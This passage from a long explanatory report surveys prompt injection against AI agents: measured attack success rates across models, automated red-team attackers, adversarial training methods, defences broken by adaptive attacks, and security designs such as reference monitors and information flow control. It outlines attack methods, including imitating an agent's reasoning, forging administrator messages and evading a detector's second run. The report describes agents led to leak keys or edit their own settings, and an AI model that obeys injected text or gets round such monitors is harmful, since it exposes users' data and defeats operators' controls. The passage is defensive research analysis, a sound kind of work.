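| 63% of scenarios vulnerable, 37% resistant | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The match is good, but two adjustable numbers can easily fit three measurements, and other mixtures would fit about as well. The 37% of scenarios that resisted were tested only against these attacks. If many of the attempts were similar, they would have tended to fail together, and a more inventive attacker might have broken some of them.

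The average of 4.7% is a poor guide to the risk for any particular agent. An attacker gains very little by retrying against a resistant scenario, and does better by switching to another target or method. If a firm's agent works in a vulnerable scenario, its risk is above the average, and a persistent attacker will probably succeed.

The newer results are even more concentrated. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on screen-based tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts. All of the successes, about 15, came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. On the Arena attacks, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but Anthropic measured 20.0%.

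### Anthropic's figures from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that learn from failure. For programming and screen-based tasks, it uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. For browser tasks, it uses attacks by professional testers. The models in the table had step-by-step reasoning turned on, though VentureBeat, the source for Opus 4.6, mentions this setting only for the screen-based result. The last two columns give the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, or one of 10 for the browser.

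| Model | Task | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Programming | 0.3% | 10.0% | Not given |
| Opus 4.5 | Screen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Programming | 0% | 0% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Programming | 7.0% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Screen | 7.1% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.8% |
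| Opus 5 | Programming | 0.56% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5 | Screen | 0.54% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% |

The table shows no steady trend. On screen-based tasks, Opus 4.5 had a perfect score in November 2025, and Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger attacks. Three months later, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against Opus 4.6. The model may have become weaker or the attacks stronger, and we can't tell which from the published rates alone. On programming tasks, Opus 4.6 likewise had a perfect score and Opus 4.8 had a poor one.

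Comparisons within one system card are more reliable. The Opus 5 card, published in July 2026, reports tests of both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 did much better on all three kinds of task. But Shade prepared its programming attacks against an earlier set of models and then used them on the newer ones. This gives a new model some advantage that it wouldn't have against a determined attacker, who would prepare attacks against Opus 5 itself.

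Newer or more capable models aren't always more robust. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 but only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a model from the same company. Reasoning before acting cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in programming, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects in the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, but Opus 5's rates may not apply to the newer model.

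The effect of safeguards also varies by task. Anthropic's products run probes, which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. On screen-based tasks, probes alone cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. With only 14 scenarios, that increase is probably due to chance. In the browser, auto mode cut the number of broken scenarios from 81 to 1.

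### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios, each of which allowed ten attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal, noting that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The improvement over earlier products is large. Anthropic reported that in November 2025, with the safeguards of that time, its attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 1.4% of the attacks the agent encountered. However, that test counted attacks differently.

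Zero successes don't imply a zero failure rate. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a user might meet, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above 2.3% of scenarios:

1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

Anthropic selected strong attacks rather than a random sample and made sure that the agent always saw them, which made the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the company's description doesn't establish that the testers had practised against auto mode.

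The result also applies to the whole product, including its safeguards. The testers successfully attacked Opus 5 without safeguards in 11 of the 129 scenarios when it reasoned first and in 15 when it didn't. In those 11 scenarios, attacks succeeded 43% of the time. These figures are more relevant to a firm that builds its own browser agent on the model without these safeguards.

Auto mode has been less reliable elsewhere. An attack on Anthropic's programming agent reportedly worked 80% of the time, according to an AI-written summary in SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) traces the finding to the security blog Embrace The Red, which published the attack in August 2026. The success rate of one attack developed against one product isn't comparable with an average over 129 scenarios, but it shows that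 a safeguard can do well on a broad test and still fail often against an attack designed for it.

### The newest models from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reports robustness as the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. On those tests, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and 1 in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads email or web pages.

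The remaining 2.87% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% on the Arena attacks come from different tests, so their similarity doesn't show that OpenAI made no progress. The 2.87% figure is also weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's later and stronger model. The three versions of GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% to 43.9% on the same attacks, so even closely related models can differ widely.

The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, an outside AI security company. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, while an attacker tries to steal data or damage a system. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model resisted every attack in the other benchmarks that included it, but a strong enough attack could still succeed. PromptArmor has a commercial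 interest in finding weaknesses that others miss.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Reflection AI tested its open model Beam against a fixed attack and an adaptive one before releasing it in November 2026. In the fixed test, each simulated task contained one planted message, written to look like it came from the user, with a harmful request such as forwarding a security code. The wording was the same for all 11 models in the comparison.

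Across two sets of tasks, the message succeeded against Beam 3.1% and 3.6% of the time. It never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and almost never against Kimi K3, but it succeeded against Inkling 1T 43.4% and 45.4% of the time. Muse Glimmer's rate was 3.0% on one set and 17.0% on the other, so the same message can have very different effects in different settings. A model can also avoid harm by doing little, as Nemotron 3 Ultra sometimes did. It followed the message only 1.2% of the time on the first set, but it completed just 61% of the ordinary tasks there and 22% on the second set.

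Adding a short warning to the agent's instructions cut Beam's rates to 0.3% and 0%, and Inkling's to 1.1% and 4.6%. Such warnings had little effect in the visual tests described earlier. But nobody in this test reworded the planted message to get around the warning, and Reflection AI points out that its results measure resistance to this one attack.

In the adaptive test, Gray Swan's Shade attacked Beam in 85 recorded scenarios from programming and personal-assistant work, with up to 200 attempts at each. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade still found a working attack in most scenarios. Its attacker had been trained against Claude models, so its attacks may have worked less well on Beam than they would have on Claude. The adaptive test also ran in different software from the fixed one, with no matched comparison on the same tasks, so the gap between the results doesn't come from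 adaptation alone.

A fixed test estimates how well an agent would resist text that an attacker has copied and spread widely. An adaptive test is closer to an attack by someone who wants a particular firm's payroll file and is willing to work for it. But it usually gives the attacker more help than a real outsider would have, because real attackers can't normally rehearse in the victim's own setting, and each failed attempt risks exposing them.

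Gray Swan has since organised a three-week contest to attack complete agent products, and Beam is taking part. The contest's results should be more useful to buyers than tests of bare models, because they will include the effect of the products' safeguards.

### Attacks in use

All these rates measure how often an attack works once someone attempts it. There is much less evidence on how often people attempt one. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, which recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect prompt injections between March and May. These had reached almost 1% of all the prompts Check Point observed. Attackers had also started planting malicious configuration files, which agents reload in later sessions, so one successful placement keeps working.

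A detection doesn't show that an attack succeeded, or even that one took place. If Check Point's software wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms would account for half of a 1% detection rate. Security researchers' tests can also set off a detector. False alarms and tests are a harder way to explain a fivefold rise in two months, unless the software or the customers changed. The rise probably reflects a real increase in attempts, though some of it could come from agents reading more outside material.

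Combining these detections with the test results gives a rough estimate of how often an agent would fail in use. Suppose an agent handles 200 prompts a day and 1% of them, or two, contain a real injection. If each injection succeeded 0.2% of the time, as single attempts with the Arena attacks did against Opus 5, the agent would fail about once in 250 days. At the 3.1% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would fail about once in 16 days. Both failure rates are probably much too high, because the Arena attacks are a selection of skilled people's best work, and most text that criminals scatter across the web is likely to be cruder.

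The attempts also aren't independent. A planted text that works against one copy of a model may work against many others, and one that fails will usually fail against them all. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, each on the Claude or GPT model it had first worked against, at least half worked again. A user might therefore see no successful attack for years, until one affects many people at once.

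Evidence of losses is weaker still. Many of the best-known cases are demonstrations. In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool posing as a source of random facts could make an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. Microsoft found no victims of EchoLeak. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, which suggests that IBM counted some real breaches. But an average doesn't show how many breaches there were, and a few large losses can account for most of it.

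Some losses have probably gone unreported, since a hijacked agent's log may contain nothing unusual and an investigator may blame the damage on a user's mistake. But the results of Dziemian and colleagues suggest a limit to how much can stay hidden. Only about a quarter to a half of the harmful actions by the models they describe also passed the check on the final answer, though the attackers were trying to pass it. If criminals were hijacking agents on a large scale, users would probably have noticed more cases.

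### The argument that attackers prefer simpler means

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) takes the sceptical view that criminals have no reason to use advanced mathematics if a stolen password is enough. The studies of phishing pages and recorded attacks described earlier support this view.

The argument holds up well for the more technical attacks. Optimising an image against four public models, or using an embedding model's weights to find a trigger phrase, takes expertise that most criminals lack, and there is little sign that they use either method. Success rates from such experiments are therefore a poor guide to the present danger to an ordinary firm, though a government with skilled staff and a specific target might use these attacks.

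Prompt injection needs no gradients. In the Arena, participants wrote attacks in plain language, and the most successful strategy was to imitate the agent's reasoning. They needed 31 attempts per success on average, and the prize fund came to about $4.60 for each successful attack. The full cost is higher because many participants worked unpaid and a real attacker has to find a suitable victim. But $4.60 is low enough that someone looking for the easiest method could well choose prompt injection, so the sceptics' reasoning no longer counts against this kind of attack.

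Whether this attack is the easiest method depends on the target. An attacker still has to use phishing against a person who reads their own email, but a few sentences may be enough against an agent that can open files and send messages, and the attacker can reuse them wherever the same model is used. Opus 5's results make the attack less attractive against some products, but Inkling 1T's results show how exposed others remain. Check Point's figures are consistent with criminals beginning to try the attack, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

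## Can training make the model itself robust?

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on prompt injections before release, so that an agent will ignore a stranger's instructions even when no other software blocks them. The method is called adversarial training, and researchers first used it to protect image classifiers. It can make successful attacks much rarer, but the benefit depends heavily on which attacks the developers train on.

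### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to lower its average loss. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after an attacker has replaced each example with the worst permitted substitute:

minimise over θ: E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

For each example x in a batch, the developer searches S(x), the set of inputs the attacker could put in place of x, for inputs that make the current model fail. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output, y, on those inputs. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the model has changed and the old ones may no longer work.

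The repeated search takes a lot of computation. With projected gradient descent, each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so a ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much. Text is harder to search. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) made 240 attempts to find a strong injection for each of 19,157 training examples, about 4.6 million in total. Training a model with 8 billion weights this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, and commercial models wrote and judged the attacks.

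The search finds only the worst input that one method can reach, so training may remove the failures that this method finds and leave others. The protection also applies only to the set S(x) that the developer chose, which is much harder to define for emails than for pictures. The adversarially trained network in the CIFAR-10 tests lost most of its accuracy when the attacker's limit doubled, and Go programs trained against one attack lost to variants of that attack.

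The formula also assumes that the right output stays the same whatever the attacker does to the input. That is reasonable for a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels. But an honest email can change what the assistant should do, so developers first have to decide whose text is allowed to change it.

### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI addresses that problem with the instruction hierarchy, which *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes as teaching the model to obey the more privileged message when instructions conflict. The method changes the model's weights but not the prompt the agent receives.

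StruQ, short for "structured queries", also changes the scaffold. Ordinary code puts the trusted request in one type of message and the untrusted data in another, much as a parameterised query separates a database command from the values a user enters. The developers then fine-tune the model on data containing simulated injections, so that it learns to follow only the request.

SecAlign keeps this format and trains the model on pairs of answers. For Meta-SecAlign, the best-known version, the developers inserted one request into the data belonging to another. The good answer responds to the user's request and the bad answer to the inserted one. Training then minimises

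−log σ( β log [π(good | x′) / π₀(good | x′)] − β log [π(bad | x′) / π₀(bad | x′)] )

where x′ is the input with the injection, π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Minimising this loss makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original model.

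Chen and colleagues identify a flaw in this objective. It keeps the new model close to the original on inputs that contain injections, which is where the original behaves badly. Their method, SecPO, replaces x′ with the clean input x in both denominators, so the new model has to stay close to how the original would have answered without the injection. With the same training data, SecPO pushed the log-probability of bad answers down to about −700, compared with −400 for the older method.

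### Marking text and screening it

Developers who can't retrain a model can change its prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for instance with special characters, and tells the model to treat it as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Developers can also add a second model, either a detector that blocks suspicious text or a sanitiser that rewrites a tool's output to remove instructions.

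*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared such defences on AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o agent and a fixed attack.

| Defence | What it changes in the agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 83% | 58% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs in the prompt | 72% | 42% |
| Repeated request | Adds the user's request again after tool outputs | 86% | 28% |
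| Detector | Adds a model that blocks tool outputs | 41% | 8% |
| Sanitiser | Adds a model that rewrites tool outputs | 74% | 0% |

The detector stopped most attacks, but with it running the agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks. The researchers designed the sanitiser themselves, and they took its perfect score mainly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

Defences rank differently in different tests. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as command-line agents. Attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence, 14.3% with explicit warnings about injection, and 25.7% when each piece of outside text was marked. The detectors Llama Guard and Qwen Guard reduced the rate only to about 44%, probably because their developers built them to catch harmful conversation. The warnings' effect on ordinary work varied by model, and Gemma 3 12B's task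 completion rate was 17 percentage points lower with them.

A detector that decides when other defences run can undermine them. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji first built a system that protected the model only when a classifier flagged a request as risky (*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, 2026). The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

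### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attacker: gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposed variations on earlier attempts, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

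Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to about 1%. The search raised it above 95% against both defenses. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's. Repeating the user's request, as prompt sandwiching does, doesn't help against this because the agent still treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

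Trained defences failed as well. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and the attack on StruQ worked in every case tested, often by imitating a system message. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a real product might hide.

MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to injected text. An attacker who didn't know about the second run succeeded 76% of the time, and one who did succeeded 95% of the time by writing text that had no effect when the agent was summarising.

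Nasr and colleagues judge defences by a standard taken from cryptography. They assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and they regard a defence as broken if any adaptive attack beats it. They tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how much work it took. Even if every attack in such a test fails, other attackers might still break the defence. People remain important to these tests. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

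Adaptive attacks may succeed partly because they make repeated attempts, not because they adapt to the model's replies. In Bayoumi and colleagues' study of jailbreaks on small open models, fixed prompts got past the final defence on Qwen2.5 7B in 9.7% of cases, while an attacker with ten attempts got past it in 45.0%. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41. Limiting the number of attempts would therefore have protected the model much more than hiding its replies.

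### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

The standard used by Nasr and colleagues is right for testing claims that a defence solves prompt injection. It is less useful to a firm choosing between two imperfect products, because it counts a defence that fails after ten attempts and one that fails after 100,000 as broken alike. OpenAI aims to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

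That cost can be measured. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost of a successful attack as

average effort per target ÷ attack success rate

and judges a defence by how many times it multiplies this figure. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts per target and succeeds against 80% of targets, which comes to 25 attempts per success. If a defence raises the effort to 100 attempts and cuts the success rate to 10%, each success takes 1,000 attempts, or 40 times as many.

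Many defences fall far short of that. In tests for *PIArena* (2026), an automated attack averaged between one and two rounds per target against six defences, and 4.6 against SecAlign++, a variant of SecAlign. Each target took about eight seconds, so the extra rounds would hardly deter an attacker.

Attackers can also reuse what they find. If a working text costs F to find and reaches n victims, each delivery costs c, and each delivery succeeds with probability p, then

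cost per victim = F/n + c/p

An attack that costs $10,000 to find adds only $1 to the cost per victim if it works on 10,000 people. Making attacks harder to find is therefore a stronger deterrent to someone who wants one firm's payroll file than to someone who can spread the same text widely. Against widespread attacks, the developer also has to notice the text and retrain the model before the text reaches many victims.

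### Attackers and defenders that train together

Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had the same problem with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks didn't produce lasting robustness, and classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers found new attacks during training. Large developers have since trained language models this way.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's actions and private reasoning, and revise the text before submitting it. One of its emails made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new model on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025, but published no success rates.

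GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and several defenders at the same time. They used more than one defender because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a single kind of attack. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as stealing a password, and may edit one tool output or a few unimportant files. It tests drafts on a defender and then submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and succeeds, and the defender earns one for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest runs of this kind.

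OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the resulting attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared with 13% for people. Part of the gap probably comes from the attacker's ability to test its drafts on the defender first, since GPT-5.5 without such access did about as well as the people. The attacker also targeted an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It forged details to make a message appear to come from an administrator, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

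OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the company's most quoted result, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user. For indirect injections in the Arena copy, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%. Harder tests gave worse results. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task they had left out of training. It resisted between 50% and 89% of these unseen attacks, depending on the test, which is considerable protection but far less than Sol's 99.95% against direct injections.

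Training can almost eliminate a known weakness. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of attacks that imitated its own reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Models from other developers remain exposed to similar attacks. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) hid text in the style of each target's reasoning, and their attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against large open models. The same malicious requests never succeeded when written in a user's voice.

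Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for recognising injections in simulated web pages and refusing to comply with them. In the company's own browser tests in November 2025, attacks without other safeguards in place succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. These figures don't isolate the effect of the training, since the models differ in other ways. Adding an earlier version of the safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, while a newer version, with better detectors and a better response to their warnings, cut it to 1.4%.

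Chen and colleagues combined their new objective with adversarial training and released the results publicly. They reused the attacks they had found for the 8-billion-weight model to train a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight processors. With 800 attempts per task, the search method from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against the undefended model on 81.3% of AgentDojo tasks, against Meta-SecAlign on 78.8% and against the new model on 8.8%. The new model also completed as many tasks as the undefended one in AgentDyn, which requires agents to follow helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can resist injection without ignoring everything it reads.

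### Tests with new attackers

All these defences look weaker against attackers that their developers didn't use. Researchers at Pennsylvania State and Purdue universities tested two versions of GPT-5.6 from outside the company. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small attacking model, with 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. At first it learned nothing, because every attempt failed. This kind of training compares K attempts at the same task, and the attacker learns only if some succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of such a mixture is

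1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With ten attempts per group, only about one group in 10,000 is useful when the success rate is one in 100,000, compared with about 40% of groups when the success rate is 5%.

The researchers therefore trained the attacker on a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, then on GPT-5.6 Luna, and finally on GPT-5.6 Terra. At each stage, it could already occasionally beat the next target. Attackers trained directly on Luna or Terra never succeeded, which would have made both models look perfectly secure. The final attacker beat Luna in 93.8% of test cases within ten attempts.

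This result also casts doubt on one of the tests of SecPO. Chen and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning method but trained a new attacker against each model, so the 1.8% success rate may be low partly because the attacker lacked early successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues attacked SecOPD, a related defence by some of the same researchers, but not SecPO itself. Their attacker succeeded against SecOPD in 87.1% of cases within ten attempts, without having been trained against it.

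Google DeepMind ran a different kind of test on its own models, with other safeguards switched off. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents search for prompt injections while sharing notes and their best attempts. The goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure after booking a tutoring session. A model can't resist these attacks simply by recognising that an action is dangerous, so the test measures whether it ignores instructions from the wrong source. The attacks would probably succeed less often if the goal were theft or sabotage, although an attacker might build a harmful result from several harmless-looking steps.

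| Model | Attack | Success | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | Search, 800 attempts | 8.8% of tasks | Chen and colleagues, its developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct injections | 0.05% of attacks | OpenAI, its developer |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, Arena copy | Below 4% of attempts | Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attacker trained in stages, 10 attempts | 93.8% of cases | Yin and colleagues, outside OpenAI |
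| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same attacker, 10 attempts | 45.0% of cases | Yin and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Luna | The same attacker, 10 attempts, no further training | 47.3% of cases | Yin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Swarm of agents, 320 attempts | 34% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind |

The outside results for Luna and Terra don't contradict OpenAI's figures for Sol, because the rows come from different tests and the versions of GPT-5.6 had already differed widely on the Arena attacks. The fixed attack that comes with AgentDyn never worked on GPT-6 Luna, so a buyer who relied on it would have had no warning that the model was vulnerable to other attacks.

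### Larger models and longer reasoning

Early studies suggested that improving models' general ability might also make them more robust. In 2024, Howe and colleagues found that size alone did little for a language model's robustness, but that larger models gained more from adversarial training. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that its o1 models resisted many but not all attacks better when they reasoned for longer. Those models are now long out of date.

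Evidence from 2026 still doesn't show that larger models are reliably more robust. Among the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger Gemma 3 model was harder to attack than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen2.5 model was easier. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a requirement of the job, carried it out and then finished the user's task. Attacks on a weak agent may also fail because it can't complete the attacker's task. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from size in models that score answers, where the middle of three sizes was generally the most robust.

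More reasoning can help a model notice a hidden purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests spread across several pieces of text. The open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. These requests were not injections. In Anthropic's own injection tests of Opus 4.8, reasoning reduced successful attacks in programming but increased them in the browser. A web agent that reviews its work can also repeat a mistake if it reviews the same false evidence.

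A model's reasoning can also help an attacker who can read it. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacker read the reasoning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model resisted 150 attempts in 61% of scenarios, down from 73%.

Attackers benefit from better models too. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when the attacking agents ran on the same model, but in only 34% when they ran on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Argon resisted every attack by agents running on the older models within 150 attempts, and 87% of attacks by agents running on Argon itself. If a developer stops retraining a model, it will therefore probably become easier to attack as stronger attackers become available.

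## Can conventional security contain a model that can be fooled?

Some attacks fool even well-trained models, so developers also need limits that hold when this happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI, several universities and the blog Embrace The Red, argues that developers should treat the model as an operating system treats a program it doesn't trust. The model can request any action, but code outside it decides whether to carry it out. The NCSC's advice to limit agents with ordinary code rests on the same reasoning.

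### Checking actions and tracking data

The main safeguard is a reference monitor, ordinary code that checks every action an agent proposes against a policy before the action runs. If the firm's policy forbids sending payroll files to outsiders, the monitor blocks the email assistant's attempt to send them, whatever caused the model to try. This works only if the monitor, the policy and the operating system are sound. Security engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, which doesn't include the model.

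Under the principle of least privilege, an assistant that doesn't need the payroll folder shouldn't have a login that opens it. But if a manager asks for a payroll summary, the assistant has to read the file, and permission to open a file doesn't limit where its contents go next.

Information flow control does, by labelling each piece of data and passing the labels on to everything derived from it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two common kinds of label. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

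readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The monitor lets the agent send data d to a group of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(d), meaning that every recipient may read d. A summary that draws on both the payroll file and a public brochure keeps the payroll file's restrictions.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its position by examining eleven attacks on real agents and recording which of five established security principles each attack broke. Most of the attacks broke more than one principle.

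| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy allows | 11 | Injected text made Claude Code, a programming agent, leak secret keys through a network command that needed no approval |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the access its task needs | 6 | The programming agent Devin could open any port on its machine to the internet, and an attack used this to expose its files |
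| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | An encoded script in an uploaded file got past DeepSeek's input filter and stole the user's login token |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't change the parts that enforce the rules | 2 | The programming agent Amp edited its own settings to allow an attacker's commands |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misjudge warnings and settings | 2 | A web page tricked a computer-use agent into running a hidden command, much as such pages trick people |

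The other attack on tamper resistance was SpAIware, in which outside text changed the memories that ChatGPT treated as its user's own preferences.

The comparison shows that security engineers already know problems like these, but it is weaker evidence that the established remedies would have worked. Information flow covers all eleven attacks partly because the category is broad enough to include both stolen data and untrusted text that ends up as a command. In several cases the researchers concede that a full remedy depends on unsolved problems. For example, Microsoft would have needed a list of every safe web address to completely close one early leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Embrace The Red, so they show what a skilled tester can do rather than what criminals usually attempt.

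### Six designs and what they give up

A developer can also design an agent so that untrusted text has little influence over its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. They follow, to different degrees, the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

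| Design | How the agent works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that requires the model to read something | Almost nothing through outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside data | Changing course in response to what it reads | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
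| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up this way | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Plans that depend on the content of that text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary code runs it | Steps that the program didn't anticipate | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
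| Context minimisation | The scaffold removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the prompt's details | Inject text through sources that remain in the prompt |

The action selector is the safest design but would make a poor email assistant, since it couldn't summarise anything. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend planning its actions before it reads untrusted text. They argue that such text should very rarely determine which actions the assistant takes, so a flexible enough plan would make the assistant only slightly less useful.

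This is true of a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, but less true of the office manager's request to answer anything simple, because the plan would need a branch for every kind of simple message that might arrive. An attacker could also corrupt a planned reply. If the model that drafts it has access to private email, injected text could make the model hide some of that email in the reply, using invisible characters.

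### An email passes through CaMeL

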